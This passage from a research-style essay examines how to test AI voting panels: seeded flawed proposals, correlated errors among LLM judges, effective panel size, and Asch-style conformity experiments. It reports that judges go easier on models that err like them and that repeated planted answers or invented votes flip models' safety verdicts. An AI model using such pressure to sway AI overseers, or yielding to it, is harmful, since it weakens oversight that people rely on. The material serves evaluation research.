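In the harshest version of the game, the fishery could eventually feed only four of the five agents, so expelling one might save the others from starvation. Rehm treats the agents' refusal to pass laws expelling a member as a major reason their communities failed. Someone who thinks it wrong to expel an innocent member could see the same refusals as good judgement.

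Many of the rejected laws look bad even if survival is all that matters. In the harshest game, 118 removal laws had previews that named the agents they would remove. Of these, 91 would have removed two or more agents at once, although the long-run shortage required removing only one. Rehm also ran a version in which a single agent could enact laws without a vote, so every removal law took effect. The share of runs that reached the end without anyone starving rose from 2.5% to 15%, but the difference was not statistically significant with only 40 runs of each kind.

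When values differ like this, an evaluator should write down the standard before choosing the seeded proposals. The safest flaws to seed are those that count as flaws under nearly any standard, such as a budget that doesn't add up or a rule that defeats its own stated purpose. If the panel has a constitution, the evaluator can also seed proposals that clearly break it. For other proposals, the test can only show whether the panel shares the evaluator's values.

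A pair of opposite proposals can reveal inconsistent voting even when we don't know whose values are right. One proposal might move 100 credits from repairs to research, while the other moves 100 credits from research to repairs. Both would rarely be improvements on the same budget, so a panel that approves both is probably not comparing them with the current budget.

### Changing the wording

The way a ballot describes a proposal can matter as much as its content. Rehm took one law from a run of the game and varied whether it would remove an agent or raise that agent's catch limit, and when the removal would happen. Voters approved the removal on 8.3% of ballots when the preview named the victim, and on 54.7% when the removal would happen only in a later round, so that the preview showed no victim.

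The version that helped the agent serves as a control, like the good proposal in a seeded pair. When the victim was named, approval was 51.9 percentage points lower for the removal than for the helpful version. When the removal was delayed, the gap was 8.3 points. An evaluator who used only one type of preview could therefore conclude that the voters were very sensitive to harm or barely sensitive to it, depending on the type.

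About two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when explaining their votes, so most had noticed what the delayed law would do. Seeded proposals should therefore go through the same summaries and previews as real ones. An evaluator could also vary the preview to see whether it keeps voters from noticing the flaws.

Reversing the wording of a question tests for a simpler problem, the habit of saying yes whatever the question is, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The evaluator asks some copies of a voter whether the panel should adopt a change, and others whether it should keep the current version. A voter with a real preference should say yes to one question and no to the other. If a voter says yes to adopting 98% of changes, but also says yes to keeping the current version in 60% of the same cases, it must have contradicted itself in at least 58% of them.

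Asking whether to keep the current version works better than adding "not" to the original question, because a model may misread the negative. The order of the answer options should also vary, in case the model tends to choose the first one. Reversed wording won't catch a voter that sincerely thinks every proposal is good, because that voter will favour change under both wordings. Only bad seeded proposals will expose it.

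### Screening before the vote

*Blockchain Governance* (2024) describes a screening stage at Compound, Uniswap, Aave and Lido, four financial services that run on the Ethereum blockchain and let their users vote on changes. A proposer starts with an informal poll, called a "temperature check", before the binding vote. In Rehm's fishery, a program tested each law and returned invalid ones to their authors, who had up to two chances to repair them. The program checked for problems such as unbalanced accounts but did not test whether the law was wise.

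Suppose 60% of draft proposals are good, and a screening stage stops 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. About 93% of the proposals that reach the vote will then be good. If the panel approves everything, the system as a whole works fairly well, but the vote adds nothing.

An evaluator should plant some bad proposals before the screening stage, to test the whole system, and others after it, to test the vote alone. If the panel approves late ones that screening would normally have stopped, this may do little harm while the screening works, but the panel offers no protection if the screening fails. The most informative bad proposals are those that can pass the screening, because only the voters can stop them.

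### Comparing a panel with human voters

An evaluator can also look up how often people approve similar proposals. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are groups that manage shared money or software through rules on a blockchain, are a useful source because their voting records are public. Members who hold more of a DAO's tokens usually have more voting power.

*Democracy for DAOs* (Okutan, Schmid and Pignolet, 2025) examines more than 3,000 proposals from 14 DAOs on the Internet Computer, a blockchain platform. On average, 96.8% of the voting power cast was in favour. The figures it collects from earlier research on other platforms range from 86% to 94%. An AI panel that approves 98% of proposals is therefore less unusual than it may sound.

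But the base rate depends on the type of proposal. The 14 DAOs rejected no proposals to update their shared governance software, whereas transfers from the treasury and motions asking for members' opinions were more controversial. By this standard, a 98% approval rate would be unremarkable for a panel voting on routine upgrades but might deserve a closer look if the votes were on large payments.

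High approval among humans does not necessarily show good judgement either. Okutan and colleagues suggest that it could come from good proposals and shared goals, but also from a few members with a lot of voting power. Members of these DAOs can also set their votes to follow other members automatically. The human figures are therefore hard to interpret for some of the same reasons as the AI ones. They also measure voting power rather than individual votes.

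*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human votes on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. Its voting agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, read each proposal along with information such as forum discussions and similar past votes, then chose the option it expected to be best for the organisation's long-term growth. The agent's choice matched the final outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter.

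This shows that the agent was good at matching outcomes, but most outcomes were easy to match. The winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. If people pass 92% of proposals, a program that always votes yes will match 92% of the outcomes without reading the proposals.

On contested proposals, where the winning option had no more than 60% of the voting power, the agent agreed with the outcome much less often, in 54.2% of 156 cases. Among the 118 that offered a simple choice for or against, it agreed in 58.1%, but that sample is too small to rule out chance. Most of the agreement therefore came from proposals on which the humans hardly disagreed. The weaker match on contested proposals doesn't prove that the agent voted badly, since the humans may have been wrong in some of these cases.

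The agent could see the votes cast so far, which might have made the outcome easier to match. To test this, Capponi and colleagues also ran the agent without those votes or the discussions, and it still matched 91.7% of outcomes. But the proposals were public and from the past, so GPT-4o-mini may have learned some of the results in training.

Capponi and colleagues also examined how the price of each DAO's token moved around the vote, and concluded that the agent's decisions were economically sound. For simple proposals to change something, the price rose 45.9% of the time when the agent supported the winning kind of change and 45.7% of the time for the options that humans adopted. But the agent and the humans agreed on about 99% of these proposals, so the two figures could hardly have differed. To learn whether the agent has better judgement than the humans, one would need to examine the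 cases where they disagreed.

Past proposals make a better test when evidence other than the vote shows whether they were good. An evaluator could choose proposals with clear later results, such as a software change that let an attacker steal funds, and give the panel only the information available when each one was proposed. Little-known proposals are best because the models may already know how famous ones turned out.

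## Counting how many independent votes a panel contains

Votes on seeded proposals can also show whether panel members make the same mistakes. Suppose ten members each approve 30% of the bad proposals. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of six or more will approve a given bad proposal only about 5% of the time. If they all approve the same 30%, the panel passes that 30%, and nine of its ten members add nothing. An evaluator who looks at each member's approval rates separately can't tell these two panels apart.

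### How voters err together without communicating

In the earlier example, a model is right 95% of the time on four-fifths of proposals and 20% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Each copy of the model is wrong on 20% of all proposals. But when one copy is wrong, the proposal is probably misleading, so a second copy is wrong 65% of the time, even though neither copy has influenced the other.

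Fortuna and Bertalanič give a formula for the correlation between copies of one model:

r = variance of the model's accuracy across proposals / (average accuracy × (1 − average accuracy))

In the example, r is 0.09 / 0.16, or about 0.56. If the model were right 80% of the time on every proposal, r would be zero.

They also show that when answers are either right or wrong, the accuracy of a very large team of copies differs from that of a single copy by at most 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*), where *p* is the average accuracy. For a model that is right 80% of the time, this limit is 14 percentage points if *r* is 0.56 and about 3 points if *r* is 0.9. The actual gain can be much smaller, and in the example it is zero.

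Different models may also share misconceptions. Kohli asked nine AI judges whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and used the majority answer of 100 people as the correct one. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those they chose the same wrong answer. If the judges had erred independently, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item.

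Kohli estimates that item difficulty explains only 7% to 14% of the gap between this panel's accuracy and that of an independent one. But Kohli measures difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, and an item can be easy for people but hard for models. Difficulty may therefore explain some of the remaining gap too.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The obvious way to look for shared errors is to count how often two members cast the same vote. This works badly when both approve nearly everything. Two independent voters who each approve 98% of proposals will agree on 96% of them by chance:

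0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 0.96

Chance-corrected agreement, of which Cohen's kappa is the best-known version, allows for this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The corrected figure is 0 when the two voters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If they agree on 98% of proposals, it is about 0.49.

Corrected agreement still doesn't separate shared errors from shared competence. Two flawless voters approve every good proposal and reject every bad one, so their corrected agreement is 1. Accurate models also agree largely because they are right. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured correlations averaging 0.49 to 0.71 between 13 LLM judges and concluded that even a very large panel would contain only 1.4 to 2.0 independent judges. But it correlated the judges' ratings rather than their errors, so the correlations would also be high if all 13 judges had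 rated the answers accurately.

The simplest remedy is to analyse the good and bad seeded proposals separately. Every approval of a bad proposal is an error, so if two members' votes on the bad proposals are correlated, their errors are too. Suppose two members each approve 30 of 100 bad proposals, and 18 of these are the same. Independent voters would share about nine. The correlation between their votes is:

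(0.18 − 0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.43

When both members have the same approval rate, as here, chance-corrected agreement gives exactly the same number.

### Similarity measures that allow for accuracy

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from a measure called error consistency, which applies the same correction to a different kind of agreement, how often two models are both right or both wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

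Their own measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice. Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement assumes that each model gives the right option the average probability it gives to right answers, and divides the rest equally among the wrong options. For approve-or-reject votes without probabilities, CAPA is the same as error consistency, so the simpler error consistency formula is enough.

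Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even after the correction for accuracy. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors were more like its own, even after controlling for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

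This matters for a panel that votes on AI-written proposals, because its members may overlook the same mistakes that the proposer tends to make. Seeded flaws from people or unrelated models won't reveal whether they do. Some of the bad proposals should therefore contain real mistakes by the model that writes the ordinary proposals.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, exclude agreement due to shared competence by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

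Models with nothing else in common might still choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but that alone would hardly explain why some pairs match far more than others. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. The rate was also higher for more accurate pairs, even when they shared neither a developer nor a base architecture.

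This measure doesn't work for approve-or-reject votes, because two voters who are both wrong must have cast the same vote. An evaluator can adapt it by asking members for their reasons. If ten members approve a flawed proposal and all praise the same non-existent safeguard, they share a specific mistake, whereas ten different reasons would suggest general leniency.

### From correlation to a number of voters

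Statisticians have long used a simple formula to work out how many independent observations a correlated sample is worth. If N voters have an average correlation of r between their votes, the effective number of voters is:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

If each vote has variance *v*, the average of N correlated votes has variance *v* × (1 + (N − 1) × r) / N, and the average of *n* independent votes has variance *v* / *n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the formula. As N grows, *n* approaches 1/r, so a panel with a correlation of 0.4 is never equivalent to more than 2.5 independent voters.

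| Correlation between votes | Five voters count as | Ten voters count as | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Kohli's nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Any five of them were equivalent to 2.0 on average, so the other four added very little. More elaborate ways of combining the votes, including weighting each judge by its accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel. Using models from different families lowered the correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for pairs within a family to about 0.39 for pairs across families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers.

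Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, and the 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent voters.

Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters on the same items as the nine judges. The comparison is rough because the estimate comes from drawing ten labels at random from the pooled answers of 100 people. For any given item the draws are independent, so they can't show whether certain people tend to make the same mistakes, as certain models do.

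The effective number measures how stable a panel's average vote is, not how good the votes are. Ten voters who toss coins count as ten. Ten voters who never err have no error correlation to measure, and any one of them would be enough. Using the effective number as a head count in the jury theorem is also unsafe, because panels with the same average correlation can differ in how often everyone is wrong together. Counting those cases directly is safer. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

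Mistakes in the answer key can also make voters' errors look correlated. Suppose two independent voters are each wrong 10% of the time, and 5% of the seeded proposals have the wrong label. On the mislabelled proposals, both voters will usually be right but scored as wrong. The measured correlation is then about 0.25 instead of zero, and ten independent voters appear to be worth about three. Fortuna and Bertalanič traced part of the apparent correlation between models on rough numerical estimates to implausible reference answers.

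Kohli's result may have a similar weakness, since at least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. On the others, a judge marked wrong may have given a reasonable minority answer. But even on the 179 clearer items, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent voters, so disputed answers don't explain most of the correlation. Before calculating any correlation, an evaluator should recheck the seeded proposals that nearly every member got wrong.

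### Latent correlation

Some research reports a latent correlation instead of r, the correlation between votes. It assumes that each voter forms a private score for a proposal and approves if the score passes a cut-off. Each score combines a part common to all the voters with a part particular to that voter. The latent correlation is the correlation between these scores. Turning a score into a yes or no discards information, so r is usually smaller.

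If voters approve half of the proposals, the conversion is:

r = (2/π) × arcsin(latent correlation)

A latent correlation of 0.6 then corresponds to an r of about 0.41. Other approval rates have no such short formula, but statistical software can do the conversion.

| Share of proposals that each voter approves | r when the latent correlation is 0.6 | Ten voters count as |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 2.1 |
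| 80% | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| 98% | 0.22 | 3.4 |

Putting 0.6 directly into the effective-number formula would give 1.6 for all three rows. The same latent correlation also produces quite different vote correlations at different approval rates, so a low r among very lenient voters is not good evidence that they judge independently.

### An experiment with 28 models

The most detailed measurements of approve-or-reject votes come from Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They gave 28 models 1,557 items of known quality. The models had to decide whether evidence supported a claim, whether a worked solution to a mathematics problem was correct, whether a program was correct, and whether an answer was true or a common misconception. About half the items were bad. Each flawed solution contained one planted arithmetic error, and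 each flawed program had one small change that made it fail an official test.

Twenty of the models, from ten families, were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The other eight were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model voted four times on every item, once with randomness turned off and three times with it on, for a total of 174,384 votes. It had to answer in a single word, without reasoning first.

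Repeated votes by one model were nearly identical, with a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three votes barely improved the results. Asking the same model several times is therefore a poor substitute for a panel, at least when the model answers without reasoning.

For open-weight models from different families, the average latent correlation was 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. After Li and Hai adjusted for differences in ability, pairs from the same family were no more alike than pairs from different families, though the uncertainty was large. The commercial models had higher correlations on bad items, about 0.90 for checking facts (three pairs) and 0.78 for spotting misconceptions (ten pairs). These samples are small, but the results fit the finding that better models make more similar mistakes.

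Li and Hai also let 19 of the models reason before voting. The correlation on bad items then fell among the eleven open-weight models, but when they compared the same pairs before and after, the fall was statistically clear in only two of the four tasks. They found no clear change for the commercial models. In Kohli's experiment, step-by-step reasoning raised the error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. An evaluator therefore can't assume that reasoning makes voters more independent, even if it makes each one better.

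### Errors that extra voters cannot remove

With correlated votes, adding members reduces a panel's errors only up to a point. In the simplest version of Li and Hai's model, where all members are equally accurate and equally correlated, the error rate of an enormous majority vote is:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

Here *p* is the accuracy of one member, ρ is the latent correlation, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If each member is right 80% of the time and the latent correlation is 0.6, the panel is still wrong about 14% of the time however many members it has, compared with 20% for one member alone. Over most of the range of correlations that Li and Hai measured between open-weight families, the remaining error would be between 4% and 18%.

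Their real votes show similarly modest gains. They measured a panel's loss by adding the share of good items it rejected to the share of bad items it accepted, weighted for how common bad items are and how serious a wrong approval is. As randomly drawn panels grew from three to 25 models, the loss fell by 21% for facts, 13% for code and 11% for misconceptions. In mathematics, where many of the smaller models did little better than chance, it rose by about 3%.

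### When errors cluster on bad proposals

In the paradox of unanimity, a unanimous vote counts against a proposal only if the hidden fault is more common among bad proposals than good ones. A shared blind spot meets this condition because it affects only proposals that contain the flaw the voters miss.

For example, suppose nine members each approve 75% of good proposals, independently. A fifth of bad proposals contain a flaw that all the members tend to miss, and each member approves 95% of these but only 7.5% of the other bad ones, or 25% of bad proposals overall. If half of all proposals are good, a proposal that wins exactly seven of the nine votes has a 96% chance of being good. With eight votes the chance is 79%, and with nine it is only 37%.

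Li and Hai prove a general version of this. In their model, more votes in favour always make a proposal more likely to be good if errors are equally correlated on good and bad proposals. If errors are more correlated on bad proposals, unanimity can be weaker evidence than a vote with some dissent. They found this in 38 of the 162 combinations of settings they tried.

My nine-member example exaggerates the likely effect because it makes the votes on good proposals independent. In the measured votes, the two average correlations were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.60. But some pairs showed more correlation on bad items, especially in checking facts and spotting misconceptions, so the reversal is possible for a particular panel. An evaluator can look for it by comparing the seeded proposals that passed unanimously with those that passed narrowly.

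### What correlation does to the voting threshold

Requiring unanimous approval is a natural safeguard, but it is weaker when members' errors are correlated. If five members each approve 25% of bad proposals independently, about 0.1% of bad proposals will get all five votes. With a latent correlation of 0.6 between members, about 5% will.

Li and Hai tested whether measuring correlations helps choose a better threshold. They used half the items to estimate each model's approval rates and the correlations, chose a threshold for each panel, and calculated the loss on the other half. They repeated this with the weight on wrong approvals ranging from a quarter to four times the weight on wrong rejections.

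| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| By cost, treating votes as independent | 52.50 |
| By cost, allowing for correlation | 50.77 |

Most of the improvement came from taking account of how much harm errors do. Allowing for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but supplied only 18% of the total gain. An operator can therefore get most of the benefit without estimating correlations, by setting a stricter threshold when wrong approvals would do serious harm. The items in both halves came from the same benchmarks, so the gain from modelling correlation could be smaller on unfamiliar proposals.

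### When voting still helps

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help.

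That conclusion is too strong. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the majority answer beat eleven of them. It lost to the best model, but an operator can find the best model only by testing all of them on questions with known answers. Without that test, the majority answer would have been a much better choice than a model picked at random.

They also note that on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions, so the 98.4% figure is weak evidence of what the models know.

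Some of the shared errors came from the test itself. Several of the hardest questions relied on a document that the models didn't have or on a recent court ruling, and one contained a mistake. Manrique and colleagues found that the strongest models clustered together regardless of developer. They measured this by raw agreement, though, which is necessarily high between accurate models. Two models that are right 90.5% and 86.9% of the time must give the same answer on at least 77% of questions.

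Voting works much better when wrong votes are split among several answers. Suppose a model picks the right one of four options 40% of the time and each wrong option 20% of the time. Most copies will be wrong, but with enough copies the right answer will still be the most common. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that a large team of copies gets a question right exactly when the right answer is the model's most frequent one. An approve-or-reject ballot has only one wrong answer, so all the wrong votes go to it, and it will win if the model is right only 40% of the time.

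Errors in numerical estimates can also cancel, because one voter can guess too high and another too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging copies of one model reduced the error by only about 6%, since the copies tended to miss in the same direction. But a team of five small models from different families did better than any of its members.

A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* were worth only about 2.6 independent voters, yet together they outperformed every individual judge. Kohli's panel was worth about as much but did no better than its best member. The result also depends on how far ahead the best member is, since a majority can outvote it.

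### Voters who approve nearly everything

All these measures need some variation in the votes. If a voter approves every proposal, its correlation with other voters is undefined. If it approves almost every one, the estimate depends on a few rejections.

Suppose two members each approve 98 of 100 bad seeded proposals. The estimated correlation between their votes is −0.02 if they reject different proposals, 0.49 if they share one rejection, and 1 if they share both. If every pair on a ten-member panel had the same correlation, the panel would be equivalent to about twelve, two or one independent voters respectively, so a single shared rejection can change the estimate greatly. Li and Hai therefore left out any voter that approved more than 95% or less than 5% of the good or bad items being analysed, and their averages describe only the remaining voters.

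The Claude town's votes, with only about seven against, are far too uniform for such an estimate.

An evaluator can get more variation by asking members for a probability or a rating from 1 to 10 along with each vote. Two members who both approve a flawed proposal may still differ in how risky they think it is. The correlation between ratings, calculated separately for good and bad proposals, gives some idea of whether members notice the same things, but it can't go directly into the formula in place of the correlation between votes. Harder seeded proposals can also help if the members reject more of them. Kohli found that the estimated effective number stabilized after about 200 items, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time. An evaluator would need many more items for more lenient voters.

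Correlation hardly matters for the most lenient panels. If ten members each approve 95% of bad proposals, a majority will approve nearly all of them even if every vote is independent. Counting effective voters is worthwhile only once the seeded proposals have shown that individual members can usually tell good proposals from bad ones.

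## Testing whether voters follow each other's votes

Kohli's judges and Li and Hai's models answered alone, so copying did not cause their shared errors. When panel members can see each other's votes, copying may make those votes even more similar. An evaluator can measure this effect by comparing how the members vote alone with how they vote when they can see the others' votes.

### The basic procedure

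The evaluator first collects a private ballot from each member on every proposal, including the seeded ones. A fresh copy of each member then votes on the same proposal after seeing the other members' votes. Suppose a panel approves 98% of proposals when votes are visible. If it approves 97% in private, copying explains almost none of the high rate. If it approves only 70% in private, more than a quarter of its approvals depend on the visible votes.

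That gap doesn't show whether following does harm, but on seeded proposals the evaluator can count the votes that change in each direction. The harmful revision rate is the share of correct private votes that become incorrect, and the beneficial revision rate is the share of incorrect private votes that become correct.

The votes shown to a member can be real or invented. Real votes show what happens on this panel, but they may rarely include a large majority in favour of a bad proposal. With invented votes, the evaluator can show one copy of a member five approvals of a bad proposal and another copy five rejections. The two prompts are equally long, so any consistent difference between how the two copies vote comes from the votes they were shown.

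Some votes change by chance. If a member rejects a certain kind of proposal 70% of the time at random, 30% of its first-round rejections will become approvals when it votes again. The evaluator therefore needs another group of copies that vote a second time without seeing any votes.

A member that approves everything in private can't approve more in public, so the evaluator should show it invented rejections from other members and check whether it approves less often.

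### Asch's experiments and two reasons to conform

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each real participant sat with seven to nine others who were secretly working for Asch. On some trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer before the participant answered. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), participants went along with the wrong answer on about 32% of those trials. When a single ally gave the right answer, the figure fell to about 5.5%.

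In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. Under informational influence, people treat others' answers as evidence of what is true. Under normative influence, they conform to fit in or avoid conflict. Informational influence should grow when the others know more, and normative influence should grow when the others can see the vote. Researchers can test these predictions on models without assuming that models feel any pressure.

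### When every member sees the same wrong votes

In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) used a version of this procedure on panels that decide whether content is unsafe. The six members were open-weight models, five with 7 to 9 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. Each model first judged items from six datasets on its own, then judged them again after reading invented answers attributed to six other people. All six answers were wrong in the main condition, while in the control all six people abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four members did.

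| Harmless items wrongly flagged | Average member | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members answer alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| After six abstentions | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| After six wrong answers | 87.5% | 100% |

Majority voting removed some of the members' errors in the first two rows but added to them in the last. If five members flag everything and the sixth flags a quarter of the items, the members average 87.5%, but the majority vote flags everything because the five always outvote the sixth. The real panel seems to have been close to this. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, switched to "unsafe" in only about one in ten of the cases where it could have, while most of the others nearly always switched or were already flagging almost everything.

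The abstentions raised the average member's error rate by 20 percentage points, although they contained no opinion. Without that control, an evaluator would have attributed a rise of 51 points, rather than 31, to the wrong answers.

These errors were wrongful rejections, but a panel with a 98% approval rate is more likely to make wrongful approvals. When the invented answers contradicted a member's vote in the control condition, members switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time but to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. The share of harmful items the panel missed rose only slightly, from 6.3% to 7.7%. However, Qwen2.5-7B switched more than 95% of the time in both directions, so a panel of its copies might well approve harmful content. The other models' caution may also be specific to safety questions. An evaluator should test whether invented answers can push the panel towards approval as well as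 towards rejection, using the kinds of proposal the panel handles.

Newer models did not always resist better. In a smaller test with about 40 harmless items per dataset, GPT-4o mini switched to "unsafe" on 78% to 95% of them, GPT-4.1 mini on 8% to 20%, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini on 12% to 58%.

### The control without a speaker

A prompt that lists six wrong votes shows the model that others disagree, but it also repeats a wrong answer six times. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) separated these two effects by removing the mention of other voters and keeping the wrong answer.

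Six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, then read a short inserted text and answered again. In the condition without a speaker, the text repeated a sentence such as "The answer is B" six times, naming the wrong option that the model had found most plausible. The prompt described this only as text that had appeared before the final answer.

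| What the model read before answering again | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six assertions of an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six assertions of a wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from six named people, in conversational wording | 66.8% |
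| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Attributing the answer to numbered people made it less persuasive on average, and only the expert panel was clearly more persuasive than no speaker at all. Paraphrasing the six lines hardly changed the result (65.9%). Lines presented as a "corrupted log" were about as persuasive as the bare text, and lines presented as a "retrieved reference" were about as persuasive as those attributed to the experts. In a smaller test with two models, describing the lines as an unrelated random string cut the rate from 97% to 52%. Hu and Qu suggest that the models treat a repeated answer as evidence and weight it by its apparent source.

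The result is less dramatic for open-ended questions, where the models couldn't see the answer options. The bare assertion turned 75.4% of right answers wrong, but simply asking again turned about 49% wrong, a difference of 26.5 points.

Also, text with no speaker may not be a neutral baseline. A model may take an unexplained answer in its prompt as a hint from whoever wrote the question, which could be better evidence than the guesses of six strangers. That would explain why adding "Person 1" weakened the effect. It would also mean that subtracting 66.5 from 79.4 doesn't show that only 13 points of the response to experts are social. The experiment shows that models abandon right answers about as often with no speaker as with ordinary speakers, but not that they do so for the same reason.

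Even so, it changes how we should read other conformity figures. If a study compares answers given alone with answers given after seeing peers, we can't tell how much of the difference depends on the peers. This applies to the safety panels, because their control used abstentions, which contain no answer. Comparisons avoid the problem if they show the same answers throughout and change only who gave them or who can see the vote.

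To learn whether visible votes distort a panel's decisions, an evaluator needs to measure the total effect, whatever its cause. The control matters more when the evaluator is choosing a remedy. If members change their votes because an answer is repeated, hiding the voters' names won't help much. A summary that repeatedly calls a proposal sound, or one agent that posts its verdict six times, might distort decisions as much as a row of approvals. In the smaller test, six identical lines with no speaker changed 74.7% of right answers, compared with 62.7% for six different named speakers.

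The members' explanations probably won't reveal any of this. When models explained answers they had changed after reading the bare text, 95% of the explanations cited the content of the question, and only 1.4% mentioned reconsidering.

In the same experiment, when six numbered people all gave the right answer, the models corrected 55.5% of their wrong answers but abandoned 24.8% of their right ones. At those rates, a voter that is right more than about 69% of the time on its own would become less accurate after seeing six correct votes. Larger models may change their answers less often, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that showing correct votes to accurate voters is harmless.

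### When others can see the vote

In a private ballot, a member votes without seeing the others' votes, while in a secret ballot, the others can't see how the member voted. To detect normative influence, an evaluator has to vary whether the ballot is secret and keep everything else the same.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a choice that has no right answer. A meeting of 20 had to decide whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt told the model that it privately preferred one fruit and that the people it had asked preferred the other. One version added that the ballot was secret, and another that everyone would see each member's name and vote. Each condition had 120 trials.

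Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was named rather than secret. GPT-5.1 hardly changed with a named ballot alone, but conformed much more when the prompt also said that the vote would count in its performance review. Four models conformed more when they had the prospect of working with the same colleagues again. Llama 3.1 8B kept to its assigned preference in all these conditions, and also when the other voters had seen the room and knew its colours and lighting. The other five models conformed more when the other voters had this knowledge, so they showed signs of both kinds of influence.

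The difference between named and secret ballots can't come from the repeated answer, because both versions contained it. But giving way over a fruit is polite and harmless, and a model that does so might still reject a dangerous code change in front of colleagues who approve it. The preference also came from the prompt, so the model may have held it less firmly than a judgment of its own. And the model may have taken the mention of a performance review as a hint about what the operator wanted, which would make its response closer to sycophancy.

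An evaluator can repeat the comparison with bad seeded proposals, showing all copies of a member the same approvals but telling half that their vote is secret and half that it is public. The evaluator can also run both versions without showing any votes. If approval is still higher when the vote is public, the member may be conforming to how it expects others to vote.

### Whether it matters who the others are

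Soffer and colleagues adapted Asch's conformity experiment to twelve open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They took questions that a model had answered correctly alone and showed it seven invented participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when they had no information about who the participants were.

On average, models followed the other participants more often (16.7% of the time) when labels put those participants in the model's own group, and less often (7.6%) when labels put them in another group. The largest fall, to 4.2%, came from arbitrary labels that put the model in "Group Blue" and the others in "Group Green". Models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families followed participants labelled as GPT models only 6.9% of the time. They followed participants labelled as humans 11.8% of the time, which was not clearly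 different from the rate for unlabelled participants.

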